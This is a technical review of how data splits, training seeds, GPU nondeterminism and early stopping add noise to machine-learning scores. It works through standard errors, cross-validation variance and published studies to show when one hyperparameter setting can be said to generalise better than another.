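# Randomness in model evaluation: early stopping, data splits and the comparison of hyperparameter settings

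## What does it mean to say that one hyperparameter setting generalises better?

A machine-learning model generalises well if it makes few errors on new examples of the same kind as those it was trained on. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer fixes before training and that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training changes the model), the strength of a penalty on complicated models, and the width of a neural network. Developers usually choose them by training a model with each candidate setting, scoring each model on held-back data, and keeping the setting with the best score. But the score also depends on chance, because it varies with which examples the developer held back, the random choices made during training, and when training stopped.

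Suppose a developer trains a classifier twice on the same data, once with a learning rate of 0.01 and once with 0.003, and scores both models on the same held-back examples. The first model gets 81.2% of them right and the second gets 82.0%, a difference of eight in every 1,000. Saying that 0.003 generalises better means that it tends to score higher with other examples and other random choices too, and these two scores are not enough to show that.

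Published comparisons have failed in this way. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) describes two systems for finding names in text, with reported F1 scores of 90.94% and 91.21% (F1 balances missed names against false alarms). When Reimers and Gurevych reran both systems many times with different random numbers, the one with the lower published score did better.

### The pipeline, and where chance gets in

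A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights of a neural network, and fitting means adjusting them to reduce the error on the training data. A hyperparameter setting is one full choice of everything fixed before training. The training data cannot also be used to choose the setting. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) explains why in the case of penalties: if the program minimised the penalised training error over the penalty strength as well as the weights, it would pick the weakest penalty available, whatever the data. The developer therefore holds back a validation set to compare settings. The winning validation score is no longer a neutral measurement, because it was used to make the choice. A fair measurement needs a third portion of data, the test set, that played no part in fitting, stopping or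 choosing.

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of "random" choices. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point during training.

Between them, Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, and Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, cover the usual pipeline from end to end:

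1. The developer collects labelled examples from some larger population. Another round of collecting would have brought in other examples, and some of the labels may be wrong.
2. A random split divides the examples into training, validation and test parts, often 60%, 20% and 20%. A seed decides which example goes where.
3. The developer, or a search program, proposes settings to try. Random search draws them by lot. A regular grid involves no lottery, but its end points and spacing are arbitrary, and Bouthillier and colleagues count that as a source of variation too.
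4. Training fits the parameters under one setting. For a neural network the training seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the examples, any random distortion of the inputs, and dropout (a method that switches off random parts of the network during training).
5. After each pass through the training data, called an epoch, the program scores the current model on validation data. When the score stops improving, it ends training or goes back to the best checkpoint. The data used for this are the stopping set, and other examples in it could have picked another moment.
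6. The program scores each finished model on a comparison set, and the developer keeps the setting with the best score. In common practice the comparison set and the stopping set are the same examples, so the same luck enters twice.
7. Many developers then retrain with the chosen setting on the training and validation data together, which means new initial weights and a new order of examples.
8. They score the final model on the test set, whose contents depend on the original split.

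Not every pipeline has all of these sources of randomness. In the language-model training runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), for example, only the initial weights and the order of the data are random.

Raste and colleagues checked that seeds control the randomness in their pipeline. They fixed the seeds for the split and for training, ran the pipeline 50 times on a data set of Californian house prices, and got the same result every time. However, they used only CPUs. On GPUs, parallel computation can add numbers in a different order from run to run and so round them differently. Coakley and Gundersen class such effects as implementation factors, as opposed to algorithmic factors like initial weights. Even tiny numerical differences can matter. Coakley and Gundersen review work by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single weight by the smallest amount the machine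 can represent may lead to a substantially different result.

Fixing the seeds makes a score repeatable, which is useful for finding bugs, but it does not make the score more representative. The developer who reports 82.0% with seed 0 is still reporting the result of a single random draw.

### Three uses of "early stopping"

The fifth step in the list is early stopping in the sense that matters for evaluation noise, but the literature on hyperparameter search also uses the term for dropping weak settings early. *Hyperband* (2016) presents a search method that shifts computing time towards promising settings, and calls its way of doing this an early-stopping strategy. *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (2019) covers the same idea in a section headed "Early Stopping". A program can drop a setting if its first score is much worse than the best so far, or if its learning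 curve points to a poor final result.

Other authors use "early stopping" to mean ending the evaluation itself. *Regret-Based $(\epsilon,\delta)$-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) examines when to end a search that uses past scores to propose new settings, and distinguishes this from earlier work on cutting short the training of each setting. Bergman, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Don't Waste Your Time*, and Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, apply the term to cross-validation, which means fitting and scoring repeatedly on different splits of the same data. Stopping it early means skipping the remaining splits. This is hard to separate from dropping weak candidates, since one reason to skip the remaining splits is that a setting has done badly on the earlier ones.

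Abandoning a candidate or ending a search saves computing time and affects which scores the developer sees, whereas halting a training run changes the model being scored. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) avoided this by scoring the last epoch of every run, since keeping the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy would have made the validation data part of the outcome. From here on, "early stopping" means only halting a training run, or keeping an earlier checkpoint, according to the score on a stopping set.

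### Three things a score might be about

The trained model $f = A(S,\lambda,\xi)$ depends on the sample $S$ of $n$ examples available for training, the hyperparameter setting $\lambda$ and the training seed $\xi$. A loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. In classification it is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate, and accuracies of 81.2% and 82.0% are error rates of 18.8% and 18.0%. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random named in its subscript.

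The error of one trained model on new data is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Here the model is fixed and only the new example $(x,y)$ is random. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of a company that trains a classifier for blood cells and sells it as part of an instrument. Nobody will retrain the classifier, so the company needs to know how good this particular one is.

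Dietterich's other example is an e-mail program that learns to filter junk from the messages each user flags. The company that sells it never sees the filters its customers will end up with. It has to choose a way of learning that works well on average over mailboxes, and so it needs the expected risk of a setting:

$$R_n(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[R(A(S,\lambda,\xi))\big].$$

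The average is now over new training samples of size $n$ and training seeds, as well as new examples. If training uses early stopping, the stopping set is held out from $S$, and the average also covers the ways of drawing it.

It is also possible to let the setting vary. Let $\hat\lambda(S,\eta)$ be the setting that a search picks from sample $S$, where $\eta$ stands for the random choices in the search and its splits. The expected risk of the whole procedure $P$, with tuning and stopping included, is

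$$R_n(P) = \mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi,\eta}\big[R\big(A(S,\hat\lambda(S,\eta),\xi)\big)\big].$$

Bouthillier and colleagues argue for this version when the question is whether one method beats another, because people use a method only after someone has tuned it. An example is the claim that wide networks beat narrow ones when the learning rate is tuned separately for each width. If the search often picks a poor learning rate for wide networks, that counts against wide networks. Eve and colleagues agree, and count the effects of selecting on validation data as part of the procedure's performance, as long as the procedure uses only data from the training sample and none of the test data.

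### Which of these "generalises better" refers to

Saying that a learning rate of 0.003 generalises better than 0.01 means that $R_n(0.003) < R_n(0.01)$, which compares the settings rather than the two particular models trained with them. With a large enough test set, the developer could establish that the model trained with 0.003 is better than the one trained with 0.01, but 0.003 might still be the worse learning rate on average. If the methods being compared each include a hyperparameter search, the claim is about the expected risk of the whole procedure, and a single pair of trained models can't settle that either.

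Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, put the comparison into a single expectation, which for the two learning rates reads

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{0.01}(x),y) - \ell(f_{0.003}(x),y)\big],$$

with both models trained on the same random sample and tried on the same new example. The 0.8 points are an estimate of $\Delta$ from one draw.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, observe that the error of a single model matters most to somebody who deploys that model, while the average error over training samples may interest a researcher who compares ways of fitting. They prove that the usual tools are better at estimating the average. For ordinary least-squares regression with normally distributed errors, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's actual error, given the input features. Schulz-Kümpel,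 Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, report that for many simple learners the two errors are so close that one can ignore the gap when constructing confidence intervals, but that the gap can be substantial for flexible learners such as random forests with many features.

Some studies measure something in between. Huang averages accuracy over repeated training runs but uses the same data split throughout. This is a good way to tell which model does better when trained on these particular examples, but it doesn't show what would happen with others.

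The subscript $n$ matters because the training size can change which setting is better. A strong penalty that helps with 500 examples may do harm with 50,000. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) rightly makes the training size an explicit argument of the generalisation error, alongside the setting. Eve and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms in their experiments on real data could depend on the training size, and ranked them separately at each size. In ordinary practice, a developer who holds back a fifth of the data for validation evaluates the setting at four fifths of the full training size, and then often retrains on everything.

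A model can have the higher mean accuracy and still do worse than its rival in most runs. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 Yelp reviews. BERT had the slightly higher mean accuracy, but XLM-RoBERTa came first in roughly 70% to 85% of runs when the models were compared on a single split. XLM-RoBERTa usually did a little better but occasionally failed badly, which lowered its mean. BERT is the better choice by expected risk, but a developer who can spot a failed run and train again might sensibly prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

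### Terms for how far a score can miss

A measured score is an estimate of one of these targets, and a few terms from statistics describe how it can go wrong.

- The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true value of the target.
- The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its own mean.
- The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and has the same units as the score, here percentage points.
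- The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate. For the average of $k$ independent scores, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$.
- The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their means, and is positive when they tend to be high together and low together.

Covariance matters here because the developer cares about a difference. For two scores $a$ and $b$,

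$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b).$$

If the validation examples happen to be easy, both learning rates score higher, and much of that luck cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. Luck that affects only one of the two runs, such as a fortunate set of initial weights, does not cancel. The developer can use the individual right and wrong answers behind 81.2% and 82.0% to make a rough estimate of how much the 0.8-point gap would change with other validation examples. But one run per learning rate gives no information about how much the gap would change with a new training sample or a new seed.

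## How much does a score depend on how the data were split?

A new split changes a score in two ways. It puts different examples in the held-out set, and some examples are easier than others. It also changes the training set, which produces a different model that may really be better or worse than the last one.

Raste and colleagues measured how much scores depend on the split and on the training seed. They kept the seed fixed and retrained each model on 50 random splits, then kept the split fixed and retrained it with 50 seeds. On California house prices, with a fifth of the data held out for testing, a neural network had a median squared error of about 0.25. The gap between its best and worst results was 0.062 across splits and 0.019 across seeds. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the gaps were 0.053 and 0.006. The split mattered more than the seed for every model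 on all four of their data sets.

Scores can vary between splits even when the data set is large. One of the four data sets covered a million home mortgages, and the measure was AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen troubled loan above a randomly chosen sound one. The AUC of a gradient-boosting model (another kind of tree ensemble) varied by 0.018 between splits, slightly more than on a set of 19,020 telescope records. Only 1% of the mortgages were troubled, so a test set of 200,000 contained about 2,000 troubled loans.

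### Separating the two effects

Let $\hat R$ be the error rate that a trained model $f$ gets on $m$ held-back examples, and $R(f)$ its true error on new data. The variance of $\hat R$ over new splits of new data is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat R \mid f)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_f\big(R(f)\big).$$

The variation in a score across splits has two parts, which Eve and colleagues call evaluation noise and training instability. Evaluation noise comes from which examples the model happens to be tested on, and would remain even if the model never changed. Training instability is the variation in true error between models trained on different samples. If each split also uses a new training seed, training instability includes the effect of the seed.

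Holding back more examples for testing reduces the variation in a score that comes from the choice of test examples. But those examples have to come out of the training data, and Nadeau and Bengio conjecture that models vary more when they train on smaller samples. A larger test set may therefore increase the variation that comes from the choice of training examples.

### The noise from a limited number of test examples

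For a classifier, the first part has a simple formula. Suppose the model's true accuracy is $p$, and give each test example a 1 if the model gets it right and a 0 if not. One such result has mean $p$. Its square equals itself, so its variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. If the $m$ examples are independent draws, their variances add up, and the number of right answers has variance $mp(1-p)$. Dividing that number by $m$ to get an accuracy divides the variance by $m^2$, which leaves

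$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

The binomial standard error of an accuracy of 80% on 500 examples is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/500} \approx 0.018$, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take 160,000. Some well-known tests have far fewer than 500 examples. The coding test HumanEval has 164 problems (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*), so a score of 80% on it has a standard error of 3.1 points.

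The binomial formula holds even when some examples are harder than others, because $p(1-p)$ already includes the luck of drawing hard or easy ones. Bouthillier and colleagues redrew the data many times for three classification tasks, retraining each time, and the spread of the scores roughly matched the formula. In those tasks, the limited size of the test set therefore explains most of the split noise, and differences between the trained models add little.

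But the examples have to be independent, and in many test sets they come in groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which means the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

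If every group has $g$ examples and any two results in a group have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(g-1)\rho$. For MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, Miller's standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. For RACE-H, another reading test, with only three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose by 10%.

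The usual intervals also become unreliable when the test set is very small. The developer has to substitute the measured accuracy for the unknown $p$, so a model that gets 30 out of 30 right has an estimated standard error of zero, even though 30 examples can't establish its accuracy exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using these intervals with fewer than a few hundred examples.

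### Ways of splitting more than once

A developer with 1,000 examples can get more out of them by splitting repeatedly. The common schemes are:

- Holdout. The developer splits once, for example into 800 examples for training and 200 for scoring. This takes a single training run, but 800 of the examples never help to measure anything.
- $k$-fold cross-validation. The developer cuts the data into $k$ equal parts, called folds. With $k=5$ this means training five models, each on four of the folds, and scoring each model on the fold it has not seen. Every example gets exactly one score, and the estimate is the average of them all.
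- Repeated $k$-fold cross-validation. The developer shuffles the data, cuts new folds and does it all again. Ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation take 50 training runs.
- Repeated random splitting. The developer draws a fresh test part of 200 examples each time, regardless of earlier draws, and can stop after any number of splits. The coverage is uneven: after five splits, about a third of the examples have never been in a test part ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), while others have been in several.

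### How much noise averaging removes

Suppose the developer averages the scores from $K$ random splits. Each score has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have covariance $\tau$. The sum of the scores has a variance made up of $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances, and dividing by $K^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau.$$

With fresh data for every split, $\tau$ would be zero and enough splits would remove all the noise. But the splits share the same 1,000 examples. If these happen to be unusually easy, every split gives too high a score, and this cannot be detected by reshuffling. Two random test parts of 20% share on average a fifth of their examples, and the two training parts share four fifths, so the models are similar. Examples that test one model also help to train another. As $K$ grows, the first term approaches zero and the variance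 approaches $\tau$.

Nadeau and Bengio estimate $\tau$ by making a drastic simplification. They suppose that the error on an example depends on the example and on the size of the training sample, but not on which training sample it was. Let $v$ be the variance of the error on one example. The average over a test part of $m$ examples then has variance $\sigma^2 = v/m$. Two test parts drawn at random from $n$ examples have $m^2/n$ examples in common on average, and only these contribute to the covariance, which comes to $(m^2/n)\cdot v/m^2 = v/n$. Hence

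$$\tau \approx \frac{m}{n}\,\sigma^2,$$

or the test fraction times the variance of a single split. Nadeau and Bengio use this to correct a significance test for comparing models.

With a fifth of the data held out, the variance of the average becomes $\sigma^2(0.2 + 0.8/K)$. For 2,500 examples and an accuracy of 80%, a single test part of 500 has the earlier standard error of 1.8 points. Averaging over five random splits reduces it to 1.1 points, 20 splits to 0.9, and infinitely many to 0.8, which is the binomial standard error for 2,500 examples. If the simplification held, repeated splitting could at best make full use of every example as a test example. Five-fold cross-validation would achieve this in five training runs, because its test parts do not overlap.

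Real models depend on their training samples, and Nadeau and Bengio say that their value for $\tau$ can be too high or too low. The overlap between training parts tends to raise the covariance, but two models from an unstable learning procedure will often disagree about a test example they share, which lowers the covariance. In that case, extra splits help more than the approximation implies, as Eve and colleagues found in their 2026 measurements.

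### Why cross-validation cannot measure its own noise

One round of $k$-fold cross-validation produces $n$ individual errors. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no formula based on these errors can give an unbiased estimate of the variance of their average for every distribution of data.

Their proof starts from the fact that only three quantities matter. One is the variance $v$ of a single error. Errors in the same fold have a covariance $\omega$, because they come from the same trained model: if that model is poor, they all tend to be large. Errors in different folds have a covariance $\gamma$, because the training sets overlap and each fold helps to train the models that the other folds test. With $m$ examples per fold, the variance of the cross-validation score is

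$$\frac{1}{n}\,v + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma.$$

The developer cannot observe $v$, $\omega$ or $\gamma$ directly and has to work from products of errors. If $\mu$ is the expected error, the square of one error is on average $v+\mu^2$, the product of two errors from the same fold is on average $\omega+\mu^2$, and the product of two from different folds is on average $\gamma+\mu^2$. To match the formula above, an estimate has to give these three kinds of product the weights $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$, respectively. The $\mu^2$ terms cancel only if the weights add up to zero, but these weights add up to one, so no estimate can meet both conditions.

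With those weights, the estimate is just the square of the cross-validation score. Because the score is a single draw, it contains no information about its own spread. Bengio and Grandvalet add that repeating the procedure with other folds does not help, since the repetitions reuse the same data and are not independent draws. If each model had its own independent training set and test set, $\gamma$ would be zero and an unbiased estimate would exist.

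The theorem rules out a formula that works for all distributions. It does not show that the bias is large in any particular case, but simulations by Bengio and Grandvalet suggest that it can be. They ran ten-fold cross-validation on linear regressions with 30 input features. With well-behaved data, $\gamma$ contributed a lot to the variance in small samples and little in large ones. When 5% of the examples were outliers, $\gamma$ contributed about as much as $v$, even with 20 examples per fitted parameter. Ignoring the covariances there would have caused an error about as large as the variance itself.

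### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

A common way to put an interval around a cross-validation score is to ignore the covariances and use the standard deviation of the $n$ errors divided by $\sqrt n$ as the standard error. Bates and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of which had any effect. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

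This is a hard case, with far more features than examples, and the problem may be less severe elsewhere. But people rely on cross-validation in cases like this, because they have too little data to set much aside.

An interval for the error of a particular trained model has to be wider than an interval for the average error over training samples. Cross-validation tracks the average better, so the model's interval must also cover how far its error differs from the average because of the sample it was trained on. For least-squares regression, Bates and colleagues show that this difference becomes negligible relative to the other noise as the number of examples grows and the number of features stays fixed. It persists if the number of features grows along with the number of examples.

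This is fairly good news for someone comparing hyperparameter settings, because they want to know the average. They still need an accurate standard error. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which runs a further cross-validation on the data outside each fold, compares its estimate with the error on that fold, and repeats this over many random splits. In their experiments, the resulting intervals came much closer to the intended coverage but required many more training runs. They designed these intervals for the error of the particular model that was trained, because they knew of no similar way to estimate the uncertainty about the average.

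### Fixed test sets

Many benchmarks come with a fixed training set and test set that everybody uses. Scores then don't vary with the split, but only because nobody draws another one. The test examples are still a sample, so a score of 80% on 500 of them has a standard error of 1.8 points as an estimate of accuracy on new examples.

Eve and colleagues point out that retraining a model ten times with different seeds and averaging the runs removes some of the noise from the individual fits, but not the noise that comes from which examples are in the test set. A developer who reports the small spread between the ten runs as the score's uncertainty will make the score look much more precise than it is.

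Fixed splits can also affect rankings. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work by Gorman and Bedrick, who found that language-processing systems ranked differently on the standard splits than on random ones and therefore recommended random splits.

There are still good arguments for fixed test sets, one of which is comparability. In a grid of runs by Raste and colleagues on bicycle rentals, the same three of the ten splits gave every algorithm its best scores, and another split gave every algorithm its worst. Two developers who used different splits could easily have mistaken the effect of the split for a difference between algorithms. On a shared test set, much of this luck cancels out, and a newcomer can compare a score with published ones without rerunning the other systems. Bouthillier and colleagues accept this reasoning but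 object that the proper basis for comparison is the population the examples came from, and a test set is only a small sample of it. Luck also cancels out only where the models respond to the test examples in the same way. If one model is better at a type of question that the test set happens to overrepresent, its advantage will look larger than it is.

*The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) covers two contests for programs that choose a suitable solver for each problem. The organisers ranked the entries on ten splits in 2015 and on one in 2017. Using one split saved them a great deal of work, but made it easier for an entry with random components to get lucky. They later ran the 2017 winner with 1,500 different seeds on one of the contest's problem sets and found that its official result had been very lucky. With its median score on that set, it would have finished third.

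The most serious argument against random splits is that they make the test examples resemble the training examples as closely as possible, whereas people will use the model on later data or data from other sources. Søgaard and colleagues compared random splits with new samples of similar text in seven language tasks, and the random splits overestimated performance in all of them. In one task, a classifier had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. It made about 80% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on sentences from a new collection of books.

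The ranking of two systems could also change. Søgaard and colleagues tested a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, with and without a final layer that scores the sequence of labels as a whole. The version with the layer did better on random splits, by 0.962 to 0.952, but slightly worse on articles from another news source, by 0.927 to 0.930. More random splits would not have exposed this, because they would have reduced noise but not bias. Søgaard and colleagues would prefer several independently collected test sets or, if those aren't available, splits that deliberately make the test data differ from the training data, for example by putting the longest sentences in the test set.

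Researchers must also choose how to split the data when they evaluate recommender systems, which predict what a user will want next. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that random splits were the most common kind in the 50 papers it covers, although splits by time are more realistic. *Time to Split* (2025) compared holding out each user's last action with holding out everything after a certain date, and found that the ranking of the models changed on most data sets.

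A fixed split may still be unrealistic. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that researchers often inherit a split from an earlier study without knowing whether it divides the data at random, by date or in some other way. They then cannot tell what kind of generalisation their scores measure. If the records have dates, a developer can split them at several points in time, which keeps the test realistic and gives at least a rough idea of how much the score depends on where the split falls.

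## How much does a score depend on the random seed of training?

If a developer keeps the data split fixed and retrains a model with the same hyperparameters but a new seed, the score still changes, by an amount that depends heavily on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the score across seeds ranged from 0.07 points on one task to 18.2 on another.

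### What still varies on a fixed split

When the data split is fixed, the seed controls the initial weights, the order of the examples, dropout and data augmentation (random changes to the training examples, such as flipping an image). In fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further, often only a small new final layer starts from random weights.

In Raste and colleagues' pipeline, the seed also determines which validation examples are used to decide when training stops, so some of the variation between their training runs comes from differences in those examples.

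Runs with identical seeds can still differ on a GPU, partly because of rounding. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) adds that the software may choose a different algorithm for the same operation, and that parallel processes may update a shared number in a different order. No seed controls this noise. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports that developers can only switch it off, which made training about 15% slower with the GPU library tested.

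Summers and Dinneen found that accuracy varied little more when they changed every source of randomness at once than when they changed one at a time. They trained 100 networks for each source on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.23 points for initial weights, 0.25 for the order of examples, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for GPU effects alone. Varying everything at once gave 0.26 points, whereas four independent contributions of these sizes would add up to 0.47.

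Removing one source of randomness therefore reduces variance little while another remains. Jordan (2023) found the same for long training runs in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*. In runs of a single epoch, however, each source alone produced 25% to 40% less variance than all of them together. Raste and colleagues even found that the gap between the best and worst seeds grew on three of their four data sets when they trained networks without dropout or reshuffling. On California house prices, it grew from 0.019 to 0.048.

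### Why tiny differences grow

When Summers and Dinneen made the smallest possible change to a single initial weight, the accuracies of the changed and unchanged networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both finished at about 90% accuracy, but they did not converge to the same network. Making the same change to other weights produced about as much variation as any of the ordinary sources of randomness. Any source that alters the weights sets off the same instability, which explains why the sources have such similar effects and why those effects do not add up when the sources are combined.

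Each training step moves the weights downhill on the loss, in a direction that depends on their current values. If the loss is convex, like a bowl, two copies of a model that start slightly apart head for the same lowest point. Linear models have a convex loss, and when Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in one, the changed copy stayed close to the original throughout training. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, and a small difference near a ridge can send two copies down different sides, where they move further apart.

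Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when two training runs end up in different valleys of the loss. They copied a network partway through training, disturbed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Then they blended the two sets of final weights in different proportions. If the blends had a higher loss than the copies, the copies had ended up in different valleys. Changing one weight at the very start was enough to cause this, but small disturbances had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, although a simple model of chaos would predict that it would.

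Randomness later in training still affects scores. When Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let it vary, the final accuracies were spread almost as widely as when it varied from the start. Two networks in the same low-loss region can make different predictions on individual examples, which is enough to change a score.

Pretrained networks are far more stable than randomly initialised ones, although more pretraining does not always help. On two language tasks, Kwok and colleagues found that the most heavily pretrained version of BERT was the least stable when fine-tuned.

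### Fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) ran an early large study of seeds in fine-tuning, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-large (340 million parameters) for three epochs with the same hyperparameters every time. Only the final layer, with 2,048 parameters, started from random weights. On three small tasks, they combined 25 sets of initial weights with 25 orders of the training examples. On a larger task, they used 15 of each.

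| Task | Training examples | Validation examples | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | 277 | 6.9 points |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 409 | 6.1 points |
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 8,600 | 1,043 | 10.1 points |
| SST: is the film review positive? | 67,000 | 873 | 0.28 points |

The scores are accuracy for RTE and SST, the average of accuracy and F1 for MRPC, and a correlation multiplied by 100 for CoLA, where guessing scores zero. Part of the large spread on the three small tasks comes from failed runs, which did hardly better than always giving the most common answer. The small validation sets cannot account for the spread, because an accuracy of 70% on 277 examples has a binomial standard error of 2.8 points, much less than the 6.9-point spread on RTE.

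As in the image experiments, fixing one source of randomness barely reduced the variation in scores. The standard deviation on MRPC still averaged 5.8 points with the initial weights fixed and 5.9 with the data order fixed.

Dodge and colleagues also concluded that some seeds are better than others, and that some initial weights do well on all four tasks. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they compared the best seed with the worst on each task. With 25 equally good seeds, such a comparison would typically give a p-value of around 0.01 by chance, and only three of their eight p-values are far below that. Zhou and colleagues found no seed, including the popular choice of 42, that was generally best on their 13 tasks.

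The "early stopping" in the full title of the 2020 paper means ending weak runs partway through training. For example, with enough computing time for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan was to start 41 runs, train each for 30% of the full length, and then continue only the 11 most promising.

### Is a lucky seed a better model?

A training run may score well because its seed produced a better model, or because the model happened to suit the test examples. To find out which, Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds, for 64 epochs each. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

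Jordan then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds gave better models, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

The reason is that the networks made nearly independent errors. One test image, for example, was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get test image $i$ wrong. With independent errors, the variance of the accuracy across seeds, on a fixed test set of $m$ images, is

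$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost all of the observed 0.149. Jordan estimated from the excess variance that the true accuracy differs between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

The binomial formula would give a standard deviation of 0.23 points here, which is too large for the variation across seeds. The formula also includes the variation from drawing easier or harder images, but the images stay the same when only the seed changes. An image that every run gets right adds nothing to the variance across seeds.

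For problems with two classes, Jordan derived an even simpler formula. Suppose that among the examples that a share $q$ of runs puts in the first class, a share $q$ belongs there. A run then gets such an example wrong with probability $2q(1-q)$, while the variance across runs in whether a given example is classified correctly is $q(1-q)$, half as much. If the models' true accuracies hardly differ, the variance of the measured accuracy is therefore about half the error rate divided by $m$. At 80% accuracy on 500 examples, this gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points from the seed alone. The formula closely matched the results on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10.

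In cases like this, seed variation is harmless to the model's users, because every run has nearly the same accuracy on new data. Retraining to find a lucky seed wastes time. But the variation matters to a developer comparing settings. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.21 points, which can easily hide a real advantage of 0.1 points, even if all the seeds for each setting produce equally good models.

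Using a larger test set or averaging over more runs would reduce this noise. But if the trained models really differ in quality, only more runs can average out those differences, as Knopov and Shvai explain in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026).

### When the seed changes the quality of the model

Jordan's result depends on stable training. After only four epochs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across runs was 0.56 points for measured accuracy and 0.52 for true accuracy, so the runs that scored higher generally were better models.

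Small data sets can have the same effect. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT on MRPC, 1,000 times each. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for BERT-large. The smaller model's top 15% of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Trying several seeds and keeping the best is therefore worthwhile for BERT-large but close to useless for the smaller model.

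The amount of training noise also depends on the hyperparameter settings. When Jordan doubled the learning rate on CIFAR-10 from its best value of 0.5, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy grew fivefold.

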